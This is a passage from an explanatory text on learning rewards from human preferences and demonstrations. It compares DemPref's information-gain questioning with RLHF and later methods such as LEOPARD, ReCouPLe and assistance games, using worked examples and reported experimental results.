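Each question's cost is initially slightly higher than its expected information gain, so under Theorem 3 the program stops immediately. But suppose it asks A, and then asks X if a = 0 or Y if a = 1. The second question now always reveals b, so the program gains 2 bits at a cost of 1.83, a net gain of 0.17. If it had committed to A and X in advance, X would have revealed nothing new half the time, and the pair would have provided only 1.5 bits, which is less than its cost and consistent with the proof.

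Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, show that this effect can be large. In some problems with noisy answers, choosing each test by its immediate information gain takes many times more tests than the best plan, because tests can be far more informative together than separately. Ruling this out requires a stronger property, adaptive submodularity, which means that no answer can make a later question more valuable. The example lacks this property, because learning that a = 0 raises the value of X from 0.81 bits to 1 bit.

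*Asking Easy Questions* used ordinary submodularity to claim that choosing questions one at a time is nearly optimal. The journal paper withdraws that guarantee because information gain is not adaptive submodular, but it keeps Theorem 3 and its proof. The stopping rule is still usable because, as long as the robot's belief and its model of the person are right, the robot never asks a question worth less than its cost, so it can only err by stopping too early.

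Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule on simulated users in four tasks. They gave a lower cost to queries whose trajectories differed mainly in one feature, since these may be easier to interpret. Using 100 simulated users, they set the base cost so that the program would stop roughly when the alignment score levelled off. They then tested the rule on 100 others. The program stopped close to the point where total information gain minus total cost was highest, and this was also true when every query had the same cost. But the researchers only compared stopping points within the same sequence of queries chosen one at a time, so the test couldn't reveal a better plan like the one in the counterexample.

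Setting the base cost this way also requires knowing the users' true weights. With real people, those weights are unknown, so a designer would have to decide how many bits of information justify another minute of someone's time. The stopping rule also depends on how uncertain the program's belief is, not on whether it is correct. If poor demonstrations or too high a rationality coefficient make the program confident in the wrong weights, the expected information from each further question will be low, and the program may stop before the person can correct it.

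## How the method relates to RLHF

DemPref requires a designer to list the features that matter. For many tasks nobody can write that list, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) doesn't need one. In RLHF, a neural network learns from people's comparisons how to score behaviour, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy, the rule that picks the system's actions, to earn high scores. RLHF is now best known for training chatbots, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed their version on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

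In their system, three processes run side by side. The policy acts and improves according to the current reward network. A person watches pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, or that the two are equally good or can't be compared. The reward network adjusts to fit all the comparisons so far. After 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. After 900, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do repeated backflips, which are hard to describe in a hand-written reward.

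### One model of choice, used in two ways

Both methods assume that people choose according to the Boltzmann model. In RLHF, the reward of a clip is the sum of the network's outputs over that clip, and training looks for the network with the lowest loss:

loss = −Σ log P(the person's choice), with the sum over all comparisons.

A low loss means that the network gives a high probability to the choices people made. DemPref multiplies the same probabilities when it updates its belief, and their product equals exp(−loss). So if RLHF used a weighted sum of features instead of a network, and DemPref had no demonstrations, the weights with the lowest loss would also be the most probable weights in DemPref's belief. RLHF usually keeps only this best fit, while DemPref keeps the whole distribution.

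The difference matters most when there are few answers. In the example from the first section, after one answer in favour of trajectory A, the cautious weights have a probability of 0.85 and the brisk ones 0.15. A program that kept only the best fit would use the cautious weights and discard the 15 percent chance that they are wrong.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10 percent of answers are random, because people sometimes choose wrongly even when the better option is obvious. Under the plain Boltzmann model, such mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference in reward grows. With the change, the modeled chance of picking the better clip never exceeds 95 percent, so a single careless answer distorts the learned reward less. DemPref could use the same correction, because its belief update works with any model of how people answer.

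The two methods differ more in what they learn and from whom:

| | DemPref | RLHF system of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Weighted sum of features that a designer supplies | Neural network that takes observations as input |
| What the program keeps | Belief over all possible weights | Average of three fitted networks |
| What people compare | Whole trajectories, which the program selects or composes | Short clips of the current policy's behaviour |
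| Whose preferences | One user's | Usually those of hired contractors |
| Comparisons | 15 in the Fetch study | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game |

DemPref can collect all the answers to its preference queries before the robot starts to optimise the reward, because its features are fixed. RLHF uses a reward network that is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have compared. The policy's behaviour changes as it learns, so people have to keep comparing new examples during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

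Their system chose its questions by generating ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and keeping those on which the three networks' predictions differed most. This rule avoids the main flaw of volume removal because every network predicts an even split for two identical clips, so their predictions don't differ. But three networks estimate the uncertainty only crudely, and on some tasks the rule did worse than picking pairs at random. The researchers wrote that the system would ideally choose questions by their expected value of information. DemPref's information gain is a similar measure, and it is practical to compute because the program has only a few weights to learn.

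Pooling answers from several people can also hide their disagreements. Suppose an RLHF system collects the same number of answers from the cautious person and the brisk one. One prefers trajectory A and the other prefers B, and each picks their favourite about 85 percent of the time, so A and B win equally often. The best-fitting single reward network would score A and B the same, although neither person is indifferent. DemPref avoids this by learning a separate reward for each user, but it has to learn each new user's reward from scratch.

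### Demonstrations that start the policy

RLHF can also use demonstrations. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined them with comparisons on nine Atari games. A policy first learned to imitate an expert's recorded play, then trained on a reward network fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons of clips. A program with access to the game's true score made the comparisons in most experiments, and hired contractors made them in some.

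These demonstrations initialize the policy, while DemPref's initialize the belief about the reward. An untrained policy in a hard game may never get far enough to produce clips worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, for example, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress because they didn't reach the parts of the game where points are available. DemPref avoids this problem because it can search for trajectories to show without first learning to produce them. Bıyık and colleagues also explain that they chose a simple reward because it needs little data, and data from people steering physical robots is expensive.

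Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined system also beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. But demonstrations made results worse in Enduro, a racing game, which the researchers attribute to a relatively weak expert. Their algorithm favoured the expert's actions throughout training, which pulled the policy towards poor play. A weak demonstration can also hurt DemPref, but it does so by shifting probability towards the wrong reward weights.

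The researchers also tried choosing clips by disagreement between networks. This was no better than random selection and slowed training, so they went back to choosing at random. This result is consistent with the benefits of information gain in DemPref's experiments, where the program was given the correct form of the reward and could measure its uncertainty much better.

The contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, probably to encourage it. The reward network was trained as if these answers judged the behaviour itself, and some agents got stuck repeating useless movements. Tests with simulated users can't reveal this problem. DemPref's model of choice also assumes that answers judge the behaviour shown, so a user who tries to coach the robot could mislead it in the same way.

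OpenAI used a similar sequence to train the language model InstructGPT (2022). It first fine-tuned a language model on answers that people had written, then fitted a reward model to people's rankings of its outputs, and finally trained the language model to score well on that reward model. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, August 2025) still described training on demonstrations and then fine-tuning on preferences as the standard approach. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons between outputs, but they often start from demonstrations too.

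Brown and colleagues count DemPref as an example of this approach, but they also identify a weakness that DemPref largely avoids. A network trained on one kind of data and then another may forget what only the earlier data contained. DemPref's belief is a product of probabilities, and the demonstration always remains one of the factors, even if later answers outweigh it.

### What happens when a feature is missing

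A neural network needs more data than a weighted sum, but it can learn things the designer didn't think of. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) tested this trade-off with 500 simulated people teaching a seven-joint arm. Each person had different weights on three features (distance from a bowl, height above the table and distance from a ball), gave one demonstration and answered 10 preference queries. The paper compared DemPref with its own method, which fits three neural networks and received no features. The comparison used regret, which is how much less reward the robot's final trajectory earns than the best possible one.

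DemPref had significantly lower regret than the networks when it used all three features. Without one of those features, it did worse than the networks, and its regret grew as it received more answers.

The table in the first section shows how this can happen. The cautious person prefers trajectory A because it stays far from the box. If the program has no feature for distance to the box, the only remaining difference is that A stays farther from the goal. The program therefore assigns a higher probability to the person wanting the gripper to stay away from the goal, and every similar answer raises that probability. It can't infer that a feature is missing, because its probability distribution covers only weights on the features it has.

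The condition with all three features was as favourable to DemPref as possible, because each simulated person's reward was exactly a weighted sum of those features. A real designer can't be sure that the chosen features match a person's reward this exactly. The results therefore support using DemPref for familiar tasks with well-understood features, and a learned reward for tasks that may involve something unexpected.

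The networks needed so little feedback because the method generates extra comparisons automatically. It makes many slightly distorted copies of each demonstration and trains the networks to score the original higher. In a study with 15 people and a physical arm, the method learned from two demonstrations, two physical corrections and two preferences. It had significantly lower regret on all three tasks than a version of the Atari method that received two demonstrations and four preferences. The corrections may account for some of the advantage. The new method also computed the arm's motion directly, while the Atari method had to learn it by trial and error from very little data.

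### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Jeon and colleagues extend the Boltzmann model from comparisons and demonstrations to many other kinds of feedback by treating each as a choice from a set of options. Even switching a robot off counts as a comparison, because the person chooses stopping there over letting the robot complete its planned motion.

A comparison includes the options the person chose between, but a demonstration doesn't, so a program has to assume what the alternatives were. DemPref's printed formula leaves out the alternatives, so shifting a feature's zero point can change the result. Mehta and Losey use distorted copies of the demonstration as the alternatives. In one variant of their system, Ibarz and colleagues paired clips of the expert with clips of the early policy and automatically labelled the expert's as better. Both approaches compare the demonstration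 with other behavior, so adding the same amount to a feature of every trajectory doesn't change the result.

LEOPARD, the method that Brown and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the agent's own behaviour as the alternatives. It treats a good demonstration d as better than every trajectory the agent has produced so far:

The probability of a demonstration d is P(d) = exp(β R(d)) / (exp(β R(d)) + Σ exp(β R(ξ))), where the sum is over the agent's trajectories ξ and any demonstrations ranked below d.

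Examples of what not to do are instead ranked below the agent's trajectories. The reward network trains on these rankings and ordinary comparisons together. The agent then trains on the new reward, its latest trajectories are added to the set, and the cycle repeats. Demonstrations and preferences therefore both influence the reward throughout training.

On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, LEOPARD reached an average score of 5,650, while the best version of the standard method, which learns from demonstrations and then from preferences, reached 1,540. All the feedback was simulated, and LEOPARD also received rankings of the demonstrations, which the other method couldn't use. Combining both kinds of feedback wasn't always best, since on Lunar Lander LEOPARD scored higher with demonstrations alone than with the same amount of feedback split between demonstrations and preferences.

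LEOPARD's central assumption, that the demonstration is better than everything the agent does, could also cause trouble with a weak demonstrator. It stops being true once the agent plays better than the person. The experiments didn't test it much, because the demonstrations came from the best of several agents trained on the true reward.

### Asking people why

Designers who choose a reward's features can leave out one that matters. A neural network that learns the features from comparisons can instead pick up an irrelevant one. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is red in every comparison, the answers fit a preference for red boxes as well as a preference for larger ones.

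In their method, ReCouPLe, the person gives a short reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward network represents trajectories. The method then splits each trajectory's representation into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. Training makes the first part account for the person's choice. In one version, it also pushes the two trajectories towards equal scores on the second part. This makes it harder for the network to fit the choice using colour instead of size.

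The researchers trained this version on two simulated tasks and then swapped the colours of the cubes. On the picking task, the learned reward ranked 82 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 60 percent for a similar method without reasons. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, accuracy was still 78 percent. However, the reasons came from a program that always named the right feature, and people may give vague or incomplete reasons.

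It is hard to say which of two trajectories is better overall when one is faster and the other safer. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) therefore let people name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better trajectory on each one. A single reward model learns to score a trajectory on any criterion described in words. The policy then learns to reproduce recorded behaviour given that behaviour's scores, so a user can later request, for example, a high score for carefulness.

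Across four physical and two simulated tasks, the method outperformed methods based on success labels or overall preferences by 38 percentage points. Its criteria resemble DemPref's features, except that the people giving feedback can add a criterion the designer missed. DemPref infers from a person's choices how much speed they would give up for safety, whereas this method lets the user set that balance when the robot runs.

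### Asking while acting

In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same environment to maximise the person's reward, but the robot starts out uncertain what that reward is. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case in which the person can act only by stating preferences. DemPref also tracks its uncertainty, but it asks its questions before the robot acts. A robot in an assistance game can ask during the task, when it knows which decision depends on the answer. Suppose the robot gives the cautious weights a probability of 0.85 and the brisk ones 0.15. Trajectory A then has an expected reward of 0.55 and B of −0.64, so the robot would choose A. If it could first learn for certain which weights were right, its expected reward would rise to about 0.8, a gain of about 0.25. DemPref measures a question's value in bits, regardless of what the robot is about to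 do, so it can ask about differences that wouldn't change the robot's behaviour. A robot in an assistance game can also keep learning from what the person does during the task, such as reaching for the off switch, while DemPref stops learning when its questions end.
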